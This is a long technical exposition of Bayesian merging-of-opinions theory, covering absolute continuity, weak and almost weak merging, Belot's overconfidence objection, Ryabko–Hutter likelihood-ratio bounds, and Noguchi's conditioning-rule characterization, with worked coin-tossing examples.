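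No prior satisfies absolute continuity for every process, or even for every coin of fixed bias. For the coin of bias p to be absolutely continuous with respect to a prior, the prior must assign positive probability to the event that the long-run share of ones is p. These events are mutually exclusive for different biases, so at most ten of them can have probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have probability 0.01 or more, and so on. Absolute continuity therefore holds for at most countably many of the uncountably many possible biases.

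Nielsen and Stewart conclude that absolute continuity cannot be a requirement of rationality. There is no measure with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous, so anyone imposing the requirement would have to say which measure a prior should be judged against. They also point out that the condition does not measure how far apart two people's opinions seem to be. It can hold when one person gives an event probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, and fail when one gives it 0.000001 and the other 0.

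### Randomly drawn priors

If no prior works for everything, how likely is a prior to work for the process that it meets? Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, prove that a randomly drawn prior has no chance at all, even of merging weakly. They describe a prior by its table of next-step probabilities and draw the whole table from some probability distribution over tables. The true process can be any measure that gives every finite history positive probability. Along every infinite sequence, the randomly drawn entries must satisfy at least one of two conditions:

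- **No asymptotic point mass.** Let cₙ(ε) be the largest probability with which any interval of width 2ε contains the nth entry. The lower limit of cₙ(ε) as n grows must go to zero as ε goes to zero. In other words, the entries must not end up piling onto particular values.
- **Mixing.** Entries that are far apart in the sequence are nearly independent (the technical condition is called α-mixing), and their variance does not go to zero.

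Then, for almost every prior drawn, the next-step forecasts converge to the true probabilities with μ-probability zero, and the prior is singular with respect to μ. A second theorem gives the same result for two priors drawn independently from the same population.

Miller and Sanchirico illustrate each condition with a population. In the first, each person is certain that the data come from a coin with a particular bias, and these biases are spread uniformly over the population. Merging would require the true probabilities to converge to the bias that the person believes in. Even if they converge to some number, such as ¼, the chance of drawing someone who believes in exactly that number is zero. In the second, each entry in a person's table of probabilities is 1/3 or 2/3, chosen independently with equal chances. Even if the true probabilities are also always 1/3 or 2/3, each entry has an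 even chance of being wrong, so the person is almost certain to be off by 1/3 infinitely often.

The proof first fixes one sequence and shows that the randomly drawn entries along it almost surely do not converge to the true probabilities. Fubini's theorem, which lets us exchange the order of two integrals, then implies that for almost every prior, the entries fail to converge along μ-almost every sequence. To show singularity, the proof uses the ratio ξ(hₜ)/μ(hₜ), which has a limit because it is a martingale under μ. A positive limit would make the forecasts converge, so the limit must be zero.

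In 1966, the statistician David Freedman had proved the special case in which the data are binary and all the entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Miller and Sanchirico adopted his use of Fubini's theorem, but they allow observations with countably many possible outcomes and many more ways of drawing priors.

The two conditions exclude populations whose members learn from frequencies. Suppose that everyone has a Beta prior over the bias of a coin, like the agents in QuantEcon's example, with parameters drawn at random. After n tosses with k heads, for large n, nearly everyone's forecast is close to k/n. The forecasts cluster near one value and their variance goes to zero, so neither condition holds, and any two of these people expect their opinions to merge. Miller and Sanchirico acknowledge that some restriction on the population is needed, since merging is immediate if everyone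 has the same prior. Their theorem is strong evidence that updating alone does not produce agreement, but it can't be used to estimate how often real forecasters agree, because they share habits of learning.

### Belot's charge of overconfidence

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot objects to how confident the convergence theorems require a Bayesian to be. He considers a forecaster who sees the digits of a binary sequence one at a time and must decide whether the whole sequence is the expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats. The forecaster succeeds if the probability they give to "rational" eventually stays at ½ or above when this is true, and eventually stays below ½ when it is false. Every Bayesian forecaster assigns probability one to succeeding.

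No finite string of digits settles whether a sequence is rational, so Belot considers open-minded priors, meaning that after any data, some continuation would bring the probability of "rational" to at least ½ and another would bring it below ½. One such prior mixes the fair coin with a measure that lists the rational sequences and gives them weights of 9/10, 9/100 and so on. But an adversary can defeat a forecaster who has an open-minded prior by showing digits that raise the probability to at least ½, then digits that lower it below ½, and so on forever.

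By one mathematical standard, an open-minded forecaster fails in this way on almost every sequence. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence. A set of sequences is called residual if the second player can force the result into it whatever the first player does, and Belot counts the members of such a set as typical. The sequences on which an open-minded forecaster changes sides forever form a residual set. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory", because it requires forecasters to be certain they will succeed at a task where failure is typical.

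Belot also argues that spreading belief widely does not always protect a learner. Freedman showed in 1963 that someone observing independent repetitions of a process with finitely many outcomes, such as rolls of a loaded die, will learn the true chances if their prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of those chances. With infinitely many outcomes, a learner whose prior meets this condition can still become ever more certain of a false hypothesis. Freedman later showed that learners with typical priors, in the same topological sense, learn the truth only for an untypical set of hypotheses, though those with certain well-chosen priors learn it for all of them.

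The sequences that defeat a forecaster have probability zero under the prior ξ. If the true process μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, they also have probability zero under μ. Seen from outside, the forecaster's confidence is therefore justified when absolute continuity holds. Belot objects that the forecaster has to be just as confident when it doesn't.

However, Belot's standard of typicality is severe. In the same game, the second player can make the share of ones swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, so a typical sequence violates the law of large numbers. If this kind of typicality were a reason to doubt that a Bayesian will converge, it would also be a reason to doubt that a fair coin lands on one about half the time. Belot uses the topological standard because a space of hypotheses usually has no natural probability measure, and he notes that topological and measure-based ideas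 of smallness can conflict.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that most of Belot's concerns disappear if we treat convergence as a claim about an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Convergence with probability one implies that, for any tolerance, the probability the forecaster assigns to being within that tolerance of the truth after n observations tends to one as n grows. For a given n, that probability can be less than one, so a Bayesian can admit that they may still be wrong after any finite number of observations.

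The difficulty also depends on the question. If we ask whether a 1 will ever appear, finite data give the answer on every sequence except the all-zeros sequence. *Pride and Probability*, a later paper in the same debate, proves that convergence is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it is not.

A Bayesian could also escape Belot's argument by giving up countable additivity, which the convergence theorems rely on. But Gong et al. show that the "modest" credences that Adam Elga, and Nielsen and Stewart, proposed in response to Belot allow a forecaster to converge to certainty about a false hypothesis.

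### Shared assumptions and uncertain evidence

Huttegger and colleagues defend the merging theorems without claiming that rationality alone brings agreement. On their reading, conditions like absolute continuity require people to share some basic modelling assumptions about the process they are observing. QuantEcon's two agents, for instance, disagree sharply about a coin's bias but agree that it is fixed. On this reading, Miller and Sanchirico are right that agreement has to be in the priors from the start, and the theorems show how much further agreement follows from a shared model.

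John Earman, a philosopher of science, suggested that agreement about what has probability zero may be part of what defines a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that scientific communities would then have such agreement by definition, and that whether scientists' actual opinions satisfy absolute continuity is an empirical question.

People may also be unsure about what they have observed. Someone who sees a coin land in poor light may become 90% confident that it was a one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. The person keeps their probabilities conditional on each possible observation and averages them using the new probabilities of the observations:

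new P(A) = Σ P(A | E) · new P(E), summed over the possible observations E.

In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015), Huttegger extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid", meaning that everyone adopts the same new probabilities for the observations. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, state the conditions. Besides absolute continuity between the priors, each person's expected future probabilities must equal their present ones, and the updates must be uniformly absolutely continuous. This last condition means that for every ε there is a δ such that any event with prior probability below δ keeps a probability below ε after every update. Stewart and Nielsen also extend the result to sets of priors, provided that the set consists of all mixtures of finitely many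 priors and each pair in it satisfies these conditions.

Even with suitable priors, merging generally fails if the evidence is "fluid", meaning that people with different priors draw different conclusions from it. Suppose a glimpse of the coin favours a one over a zero by three to one. A person who began by giving a one probability 0.5 moves to 0.75, but a person who began at 0.1 moves only to 0.25.

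### Consensus or polarization

Absolute continuity can also fail only in part. Relative to the prior, any true process splits into two components,

μ = δ · μₐ + (1 − δ) · μₛ,

where μₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ and μₛ is singular with respect to it. Nielsen and Stewart call δ the degree of absolute continuity. It gives the probabilities of the two outcomes in their result: the measures reach consensus with μ-probability δ and polarize with μ-probability 1 − δ. In the earlier example of a true process that picks a coin of bias 0.6 or 0.7, δ is ½.

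This is because sampling from μ amounts to tossing a coin with bias δ to decide whether μₐ or μₛ generates the data. If μₐ generates the data, both μ and ξ merge with μₐ by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, so they merge with each other. If μₛ does, μ merges with μₛ, but some event is certain under μₛ and impossible under ξ. Conditioning changes neither probability, so ξ stays at distance 1 from μₛ, and its distance from μ tends to 1. The sum of squared Hellinger distances distinguishes the two cases because it is finite on almost all sequences that lead to consensus and infinite on almost all that lead to polarization.

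Nielsen and Stewart weaken absolute continuity only for events that no finite amount of data can settle, and this is enough to make polarization possible again. They conclude that the original guarantee results largely from a strong assumption. But polarization in their sense concerns the whole future, and it can coexist with excellent forecasts. The slow coin has δ = 0, yet on the 10,000th toss the forecaster's probability is off by only 0.004.

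## Accurate short-range forecasts without absolute continuity

Many decisions depend only on the near future, so they do not need everything that absolute continuity guarantees. Suppose a decision-maker receives a payoff between 0 and 1 after each observation and discounts the future, so that each payoff counts γ times as much as the one before it. If we scale the weights to sum to one, the payoffs after the next k observations have total weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the payoffs after the 44th carry less than 1% of the total weight.

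Suppose that ξ and μ differ by at most ε on every event that the next k observations settle. For any plan of action, the expected payoffs under the two measures differ by at most ε + γᵏ. The best plan under ξ is therefore at most 2(ε + γᵏ) worse under μ than the best plan under μ. With γ = 0.9, k = 44 and ε = 0.01, this loss is below 0.04. Under weak merging we can make the loss as small as we like by choosing a large k and then waiting for ε to shrink. For this reason Kalai and Lehrer could replace strong merging with weak merging for players who discount future payoffs, and Noguchi notes that the literature has mainly used weak merging since.

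The calculation assumes that the decision-maker's choices do not affect the observations and that payoffs are bounded. A more patient person has to look further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the remaining weight falls below 1% only after 459 observations. Someone who holds a bet on the long-run share of ones does not discount at all, so weak merging gives no guarantee about that bet.

### From one step to many

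Weak merging covers every fixed horizon, but we only have to check the next observation. We can replace μ's probabilities for the next k observations with ξ's one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most the expected gap between the two forecasts at that step, with the expectation taken under μ. The distance over k observations is therefore at most the sum of the k expected gaps. If each expected gap is at most 0.001, the distance over the next ten observations is at most 0.01.

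We still need to show that the expected gaps go to zero. They depend on all the ways the data might continue, not just on what actually happens. The martingale proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem had the same difficulty, and we can use Lévy's theorem in the same way here. Wₘ is now the largest one-step gap from time m onwards. So if the one-step gaps go to zero with μ-probability one, the expected gaps do too.

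The argument fails for an infinite horizon because it would have to add up infinitely many gaps, and their sum need not be small.

### A uniform prior and a coin of bias 0.65

Suppose the forecaster has a uniform prior over the bias of a coin, and the true coin has bias 0.65. After n tosses with s ones, the forecaster assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to a one on the next toss. The prior pulls this forecast towards one half by 0.3/(n + 2) on average, and the share of ones fluctuates around 0.65 with a standard deviation of about 0.477/√n. After 100 tosses the first error is about 0.003 and the second about 0.047. The fluctuation dominates, so the total error is of order 1/√n. The error goes to zero with probability one by the law of large numbers, so the forecaster merges weakly with the true process.

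The distance over the whole future nevertheless stays at 1, because a long-run share of exactly 0.65 has probability zero under the prior, even after updating on any number of tosses. QuantEcon derives this for Beta priors, and the argument works for any prior that assigns probability zero to the exact bias.

The table shows how little this distance reveals about ordinary forecasts. Its third column assumes that the share of ones so far is 0.65.

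| Tosses so far | Typical error for the next toss | Forecaster's probability that the long-run share is between 0.64 and 0.66 | Distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0048 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00048 | above 0.999 | 1 |

So the forecaster can learn much about the infinite future, including the limiting frequency to any given accuracy. The forecasts can be wrong in the limit only for events whose probability jumps when the bias is exactly 0.65, such as the event that the frequency tends to 0.65.

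The forecasts are reliable over a horizon that grows with the data but is always much shorter than the record of past tosses. The expected KL divergence for toss n + 1 is about 1/(2n), so the sum over the next k tosses is about ½ ln(1 + k/n). For the next ten tosses after 1,000, the sum is 0.005, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most 0.05 on average. But if k equals n, the sum is about 0.35 however large n is. The forecaster's standard deviation for the number of ones in the next n tosses is about 41% too large, because it includes uncertainty about the bias as well as the randomness of the tosses.

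The example also applies to QuantEcon's two agents, who had opposite priors about a coin of fixed bias 0.65. Neither agent's prior satisfies absolute continuity with respect to that coin, but the distance between the agents still fell in the simulation. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, each agent's beliefs about the bias approach a normal curve with mean s/n and variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true bias. This curve does not depend on the prior, so the agents merge strongly with each other, though each stays at distance 1 from the truth. Their agreement about the whole future is therefore not evidence that either is right about it.

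### The narrow gap between weak merging and absolute continuity

Next-toss forecasts for the slow-drifting coin are also accurate, although the coin's measure is singular to the prior. The forecaster in that example learned nothing, and the forecasts improved only because the true bias drifted towards the bias the forecaster assumed. A forecaster with the uniform prior does learn from the data, but the errors shrink like 1/√n in both cases.

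This rate is slightly too slow for absolute continuity. According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), weak merging under absolute continuity happens at the rate 1/√t, except at a set of times whose share goes to zero. This follows from the Hellinger test. Total variation distance is never larger than Hellinger distance, so under absolute continuity the squared one-step gaps have a finite sum along almost every sequence. For any small ε, each time t at which the gap is larger than ε/√t adds at least ε²/t to that sum. The reciprocals 1/t of these times must therefore have a finite sum, which requires their share of all times to go to zero. So under absolute continuity, the errors at most times are eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of 1/√t. The uniform prior's errors are about 0.477/√n, so they narrowly fail this requirement.

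In the other direction, fast enough weak merging implies absolute continuity, and *The speed of rational learning* puts the threshold at the rate 1/t. The relevant inequality is H² ≤ 2T, which Huttegger and colleagues list with Pinsker's. If the one-step gaps T have a finite sum, so do the squared Hellinger distances, and absolute continuity follows. Gaps that shrink like 1/t^1.01 are small enough, but gaps of about 1/t can be slightly too large. For example, when the true process produces only ones, Laplace's rule is off by exactly 1/(n + 2) after n observations. These errors have an infinite sum, and the measures are singular.

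### Errors that become rare but never stop

Suppose the forecaster is certain the coin is fair, but its bias is 0.9 on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it is fair on the rest. The forecaster is off by 0.4 on only 20 of the first million tosses, but the errors never stop. So, as in the earlier example with errors at the powers of two, almost weak merging holds but weak merging fails. The same is true for longer forecasts. A forecast of the next ten tosses is affected only if it includes one of the biased tosses, which happens at no more than 200 of the first million starting points.

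Whether such errors matter depends on the stakes. Suppose the forecaster accepts an even bet of $1 on each toss, and an opponent who knows the process bets on a one whenever the toss number is a power of two. The forecaster's expected loss is $0.80 on each of these tosses, or $16 over the first million, so the average loss per toss goes to zero. But if the stake on toss n is n dollars, the expected losses by toss 524,288 total about $839,000, or $1.60 per toss, and the average never converges to zero.

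More data will not help, because the prior includes no hypothesis that gives tosses numbered by a power of two a different probability. The forecaster's overall score would not reveal the problem either. Each of those tosses adds an expected 0.368 in extra log loss, or about 7.4 over the first million tosses. The uniform prior's expected extra loss on the coin of bias 0.65 is about 6.2 over the same period. The totals are similar, but the uniform prior's loss comes from a million small errors that keep shrinking, while the fair-coin forecaster's comes from 20 large ones.

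### How fast the likelihood ratio may shrink

Total log loss is nevertheless the key to almost weak merging. Let

Lₙ = ln(μ(hₙ)/ξ(hₙ)),

which is the forecaster's total extra log loss on the actual data. Under dominance, Lₙ never exceeds a fixed bound. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, asked what remains true if the constant in the definition of dominance may shrink with time:

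ξ(hₙ) ≥ cₙ · μ(hₙ) for every history hₙ of length n.

This is the same as requiring Lₙ ≤ ln(1/cₙ) on every history. If the coefficients cₙ may shrink exponentially, the condition is uninformative. A fair-coin prior assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to every history of n tosses, so it satisfies the condition with cₙ = 2⁻ⁿ whatever the true process is.

The uniform prior has much larger coefficients. For a history with s ones in n tosses of a coin with bias p,

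μ(hₙ)/ξ(hₙ) = (n + 1) · [n!/(s!(n − s)!)] · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

Everything after the factor n + 1 is the probability of getting exactly s ones, which is at most 1. So cₙ = 1/(n + 1) works for every bias. Ryabko and Hutter note that no larger coefficient does, because a coin that always lands on one attains the bound.

Coefficients that shrink more slowly than exponentially are enough for accuracy on average. Let dₜ be the KL divergence between the two forecasts for step t. Likelihood ratios multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add up, and the expected sum of d₁, …, dₙ under μ equals the expected value of Lₙ. Dividing by n gives

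expected average of dₜ ≤ (1/n) ln(1/cₙ),

and the right-hand side goes to zero exactly when the coefficients shrink more slowly than exponentially. For the uniform prior, the bound is 0.0069 after 1,000 tosses and 0.000014 after a million.

This result concerns an average over all the sequences that μ might produce. To get one that holds with μ-probability one, suppose first that all forecasts, under both measures, stay between η and 1 − η for some η above zero. Let lₜ be the extra log loss on step t, so that Lₙ is the sum of l₁, …, lₙ. Given the past, the expected value of lₜ under μ is dₜ, so we can write

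(1/n) Σ dₜ = Lₙ/n − (1/n) Σ (lₜ − dₜ), with both sums over the first n steps.

The differences lₜ − dₜ have expected value zero given the past, and they are bounded because the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, for example, |lₜ| is at most ln 9 ≈ 2.2. By a law of large numbers, the average of these differences therefore goes to zero with probability one. So if Lₙ/n goes to zero, the average KL divergence does too.

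Almost weak merging follows. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the average one-step gap is at most half the average KL divergence, so the average gap also goes to zero. The share of times with a gap above any fixed ε therefore goes to zero too. For example, if the average gap is 0.001, at most 1% of the gaps can be above 0.1. The same law of large numbers extends this result to any fixed number of steps ahead.

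The converse also holds for forecasts that stay between η and 1 − η. The KL divergence is then at most the squared gap divided by η(1 − η), so if large gaps become rare, the average KL divergence vanishes and Lₙ/n goes to zero. But if the forecaster uses the fair-coin prior and the true coin has a fixed bias of 0.65, Lₙ/n tends to 0.046. The ratio ξ(hₙ)/μ(hₙ) then shrinks like e^(−0.046n), and the forecaster is off by 0.15 on every toss.

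Forecasts can also come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and then a single observation can add a huge amount to Lₙ. Ryabko and Hutter prove that the average KL divergence still goes to zero with μ-probability one if

Σ (ln(1/cₙ))² / n² is finite, summed over all n.

Coefficients that shrink like a power of 1/n meet this condition, and so does cₙ = exp(−√n / ln n). *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives the same examples. Ryabko and Hutter left open whether every rate slower than exponential is enough for the average KL divergence, or at least for the average gap between the forecasts.

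For the average gap the answer is yes, and the bet that Vovk's Sceptic makes shows why. Suppose Sceptic makes that bet against μ at every step, so that each observation multiplies the money by √(ξ/μ) divided by the affinity. If μ generates the data, these bets are fair, so the money is a martingale and with probability one it stays below some level K. Taking logarithms gives

sum of the squared Hellinger distances over the first n steps ≤ Lₙ + 2 ln K.

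Since the squared gap is at most the squared Hellinger distance, the average squared gap is at most (Lₙ + 2 ln K)/n. This bound goes to zero whenever Lₙ/n does, with no restrictions on the forecasts. The next table lists what follows from each rate.

| Coefficients cₙ | Example | What follows with μ-probability one |
|---|---|---|
| constant | the prior gives the true process weight ½ | strong merging |
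| 1/(n + 1) | uniform prior, coin of any fixed bias | average KL divergence goes to zero; almost weak merging |
| exp(−n / ln n) | | almost weak merging |
| 2⁻ⁿ | fair-coin prior, any process | nothing |

Weak merging does not appear in the table because no rate at which the coefficients shrink to zero guarantees it. In the powers-of-two example, each of the 20 special tosses in the first million can multiply the ratio μ(hₙ)/ξ(hₙ) by at most 1.8, so the ratio for the fair-coin prior is at most about 127,000. For the uniform prior, it can reach 1,000,001. The fair-coin prior therefore has larger coefficients, but only the uniform prior merges weakly. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any coefficients that go to zero, however slowly, some prior and process satisfy the condition even though the forecasts are badly off infinitely often. Their construction makes the errors rare enough to satisfy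 the condition.

### Belief spread around the truth

In practice the likelihood ratio often shrinks slowly because the prior includes many hypotheses close to the truth, even if the truth has no weight. Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved that almost weak merging holds whenever the prior is "diffused around" the true process, and gave a necessary and sufficient condition for it. Miller and Sanchirico, who criticize this whole approach, describe Lehrer and Smorodinsky's "compatibility assumption" as weaker than absolute continuity.

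One way to see why nearby hypotheses are enough uses the shrinking coefficients. Suppose that for every ε above zero, the prior gives some positive total weight w to hypotheses that always assign each possible next observation at least e^(−ε) times its true probability. Over n steps, each of these hypotheses loses at most a factor e^(−εn), so

ξ(hₙ) ≥ w · e^(−εn) · μ(hₙ), and therefore Lₙ/n ≤ ε + (1/n) ln(1/w).

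As n grows, the last term goes to zero however small w is. Since we can choose any ε, Lₙ/n also goes to zero, and almost weak merging follows.

For example, suppose the prior gives positive weight to every rational bias between 0 and 1 and none to any other, and the true bias is 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071. The prior assigns probability 1 to the long-run share being rational, while the true measure assigns this probability 0, so the two measures are singular. The condition still holds, even though the prior excludes the true bias, because it gives positive weight to rational biases arbitrarily close to 1/√2.

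Alvaro Sandroni proposed a different weakening, called almost absolute continuity, for players in repeated games. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) presents the first conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating to lead players to equilibrium. The condition therefore concerns the convergence of the players' behaviour, not just the accuracy of their forecasts.

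### How an extra hypothesis can spoil a forecaster

Absolute continuity has the practical advantage of surviving when we add hypotheses to the prior. If ξ satisfies it, so does an equal mixture of ξ with any other measure, because the mixture gives probability zero only to events that have probability zero under ξ. Ryabko and Hutter show that weak merging, by contrast, can be lost when another measure is mixed in.

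In their example the true process produces only ones, and the first forecaster gives a one on step n the probability n/(n + 1), as Laplace's rule does. A rival is certain of a one at every step except steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. At such a step n, the rival gives a one a probability of only 1/√n. Now let a third forecaster mix the two, with weight one half each. Between the special steps the rival predicts slightly better than Laplace's rule, so its weight grows. Just before step 65,536 it holds 99.8% of the weight, and the mixture inherits its next mistake:

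| Step | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture's probability of a one | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.006 |

Each mistake reduces the rival's weight to about two thirds, but the long run of ones that follows restores it. Laplace's rule alone merges weakly with this process, while the mixture's errors at these steps keep getting worse. Bayes' rule moves the weight to the hypothesis that has predicted better so far, which need not predict better on the next step.

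Mixing can spoil the forecasts only at rare steps, because it at most halves the coefficients cₙ, so the mixture still merges almost weakly. More generally, Ryabko and Hutter prove that if the expected average KL divergence goes to zero for one forecaster, it also does for the equal mixture, whose total expected KL divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher.

This protection is missing if a forecaster's average gap goes to zero but the KL divergence does not. Suppose the true coin is fair, and a forecaster assigns probability 1/2 to a one except on a few very rare tosses, where it assigns probability zero. Sooner or later one of these rare tosses lands on one. If the forecaster keeps using the same table of forecasts, its average gap still goes to zero. But if we had mixed this forecaster with a coin of bias 1/3, that toss would reduce the good forecaster's weight to zero, and the mixture would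 assign probability 1/3 to a one on every later toss.

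## Which sets of processes a single prior can learn

The conditions so far compare a prior with one true process. But a forecaster must choose the prior before seeing any data, so it should work for every process that might be the true one. We say a prior learns a set of processes if it merges with each member whenever that member generates the data. No prior learns the set of all processes, because for any forecaster some process always produces the outcome that the forecaster thinks less likely. Which smaller sets a prior can learn depends on the kind of merging.

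A single prior can learn any countable set of processes in the strong sense. A mixture that gives every member a positive weight has a grain of truth whichever member generates the data, so it merges strongly with all of them. But many familiar sets are uncountable. For example, the uniform prior learns the set of coins of fixed bias in the weak sense, but no prior learns it in the strong sense.

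### Conditioning rules

Noguchi characterizes the sets of processes that a prior can learn in the sense of weak merging. To learn from frequencies, a forecaster has to treat some histories as alike. A conditioning rule specifies which ones by dividing all finite histories into finitely many classes. The first-order Markov rule, for example, has one class for histories that end in a one and another for histories that end in a zero. A process fits this rule if the probability that the next bit is a one depends only on the class, as when it is 2/3 after a one and 1/3 after a zero. The coarsest rule puts all histories in a single class, and the processes that fit it exactly are repeated tosses of a coin with fixed bias.

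A rule approximates a process to within ε if the process's next-step probabilities after any two histories in the same class differ by at most ε. Every process has such a rule for every ε above zero. For ε = 0.1, we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and put two histories in the same class if their next-step probabilities fall in the same interval. Requiring a rule therefore doesn't restrict a single process, but requiring one countable family to contain such rules for every process in a set does restrict the set.

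A family of rules eventually generates a process μ if, for every ε > 0, some rule in the family approximates μ to within ε from some time on. That time can differ between sequences, and the approximation can fail on a set of sequences with μ-probability zero. For example, the coarsest rule eventually generates the slow-drifting coin, whose bias on toss n is 0.5 + 0.4/√n, because the bias stays between 0.5 and 0.51 from toss 1,600 on. It also eventually generates Leike's process, which is a fair coin after the first zero.

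Noguchi's theorem is:

*A single prior weakly merges with every process in a set if and only if some countable family of conditioning rules eventually generates every process in the set.*

To prove one direction, we start with a prior that learns the set and sort histories by its forecasts, using intervals of width 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This gives a countable family of rules. Once the forecasts are within 0.005 of the true probabilities, we compare two histories in the same class of the rule with intervals of width 0.01. The prior's forecasts after them differ by at most 0.01, so the true probabilities differ by at most 0.02. The same argument works for any other tolerance, so the family eventually generates every process that the prior learns.

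### A prior built from frequencies

For the other direction, Noguchi constructs a prior from any countable family of rules. We can assume that each rule refines the one before, since we can replace each rule by the common refinement of all the rules up to it. The forecaster starts with the classes of the first rule and forecasts, in each class, the frequency of ones observed so far after histories in that class. Once a class has supplied enough observations, the forecaster splits it into the classes of the next rule. Each new class starts with observations borrowed from the class it came from and adds its own as they arrive:

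forecast of a one = (borrowed ones + new ones) / (borrowed observations + new observations).

Suppose the first rule puts all histories in a single class, the second classifies them by their last observation, the third by their last two, and so on. If the first eight observations include five ones and the forecaster then switches to the second rule, both new classes begin with a forecast of 5/8. If the next observation that follows a one is also a one, the forecast after a one rises to 6/9, while the forecast after a zero stays at 5/8.

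The forecaster has to keep switching to finer rules, because the true process may need them. But a class that splits too early leaves its successors with too few observations. Noguchi lets a class split only after it has supplied

n₀ ≥ (i²/2) · [i + ln(Nᵢ / (1 − e^(−2/i²)))]

observations, where i is the position of the next rule in the list and Nᵢ is its number of classes. For the Markov rules this gives:

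| Observations that the next rule looks back on | Number of classes | Observations needed before a class splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 66 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,334 |

The formula comes from a bound on the probability of unrepresentative samples. Suppose the true probabilities of a one after histories in some class all lie between l and L. Noguchi proves that the share of ones in the first n observations from the class falls below l − 1/i or above L + 1/i with probability at most 2e^(−2n/i²), just as for independent tosses. Adding these bounds over all classes of rule i and all sample sizes from n₀ on gives at most 2e^(−i). The sum of these totals over all i is finite, so with probability one only finitely many such errors occur. If the family eventually generates the true process, rules far enough down the list group together only histories with nearly equal probabilities,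 so l and L also become arbitrarily close. By then, the coarser class that supplied the borrowed observations also has this property, so borrowing them causes no lasting error.

This construction specifies every next-step probability, so it determines a prior without needing a list of candidate processes. But the guarantee is only asymptotic, and learning can be slow. Each of the 512 classes defined by the last nine observations must contain 1,334 observations before all the classes defined by the last ten are in use, which requires at least 683,000 observations in total.

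### What the theorem covers

The coarsest rule alone generates every coin of fixed bias, so one prior learns them all. The Markov rules of all orders form a countable family, so one prior also learns Markov processes of every order, whatever their probabilities.

Some simple processes are not Markov of any order. Suppose the probability of a one is 0.2 when the number of ones so far is even and 0.7 when it is odd. After a long run of zeros, the recent observations do not determine which case applies. A rule that sorts histories into two classes, even and odd, describes this process exactly. A finite automaton is a device with finitely many internal states that updates its state with each observation. Noguchi shows that the rules such automata can follow form a countable family, so one prior learns all processes of this kind.

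A larger countable family contains every rule for which an algorithm can decide whether two histories belong to the same class. This family generates every process whose next-step probabilities are computable, because an algorithm that computes those probabilities can use approximate values of them to sort histories into classes. It also generates processes whose classes are computable but whose probabilities are not, such as a coin with an incomputable bias. Noguchi developed the theory for repeated games, where these families provide examples for an impossibility theorem by John Nachbar.

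The theorem for almost weak merging has the same form. A family of rules almost generates a process if, for every ε above zero, some rule in the family approximates the process to within ε at all times except a set of times whose share goes to zero. There is a single prior that merges almost weakly with every process in a set if and only if some countable family almost generates them all. Noguchi changes only the criterion for switching rules. The forecaster must also wait until the sample sizes required for all classes of all rules up to the next one add up to a small fraction of the observations from the current class. In the Markov example, the first switch comes after 18 observations instead of 8, and a class of the second rule needs 251 instead of 27. The modified prior still merges weakly with every process that the family eventually generates.

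The two theorems differ on processes with bias 0.9 at some of the powers of two and 0.5 at all remaining steps. There are uncountably many such processes, one for each set of powers of two. The coarsest rule almost generates them all, so a single prior merges almost weakly with each, but no prior merges weakly with all of them. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin for each power of two to decide whether the bias there is 0.9. The earlier data carry no information about this choice, so any forecast for that step has at least an even chance of being off by 0.2 or more. For almost every choice of the set, errors of this size therefore occur at infinitely many steps.

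### Strong merging and countable approximation

Strong merging has a simpler characterization. Ryabko (2009) proves in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* that some prior merges strongly with every process in a set exactly when the set is separable in total variation distance, meaning that it has a countable subset with processes arbitrarily close to every member. Any mixture that gives positive weight to each process in that subset learns the whole set.

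Every member μ is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. If μ gives an event A positive probability ε, the subset contains a process within ε/2 of μ, which gives A a probability of at least ε/2. This process has positive weight in the mixture, so the mixture also gives A a positive probability.

Conversely, suppose some prior ξ learns the set. Each member then has a density with respect to ξ that is positive on a set of sequences with positive ξ-probability. We pick members one at a time, each time choosing one whose set of sequences covers nearly as much as possible of the ξ-probability not yet covered. Since the total cannot exceed one, the ξ-probability that any further member could add shrinks to zero. The countably many members we pick therefore cover every other member's set of sequences, except for a part with ξ-probability zero, and a mixture of them learns the whole set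 of processes.

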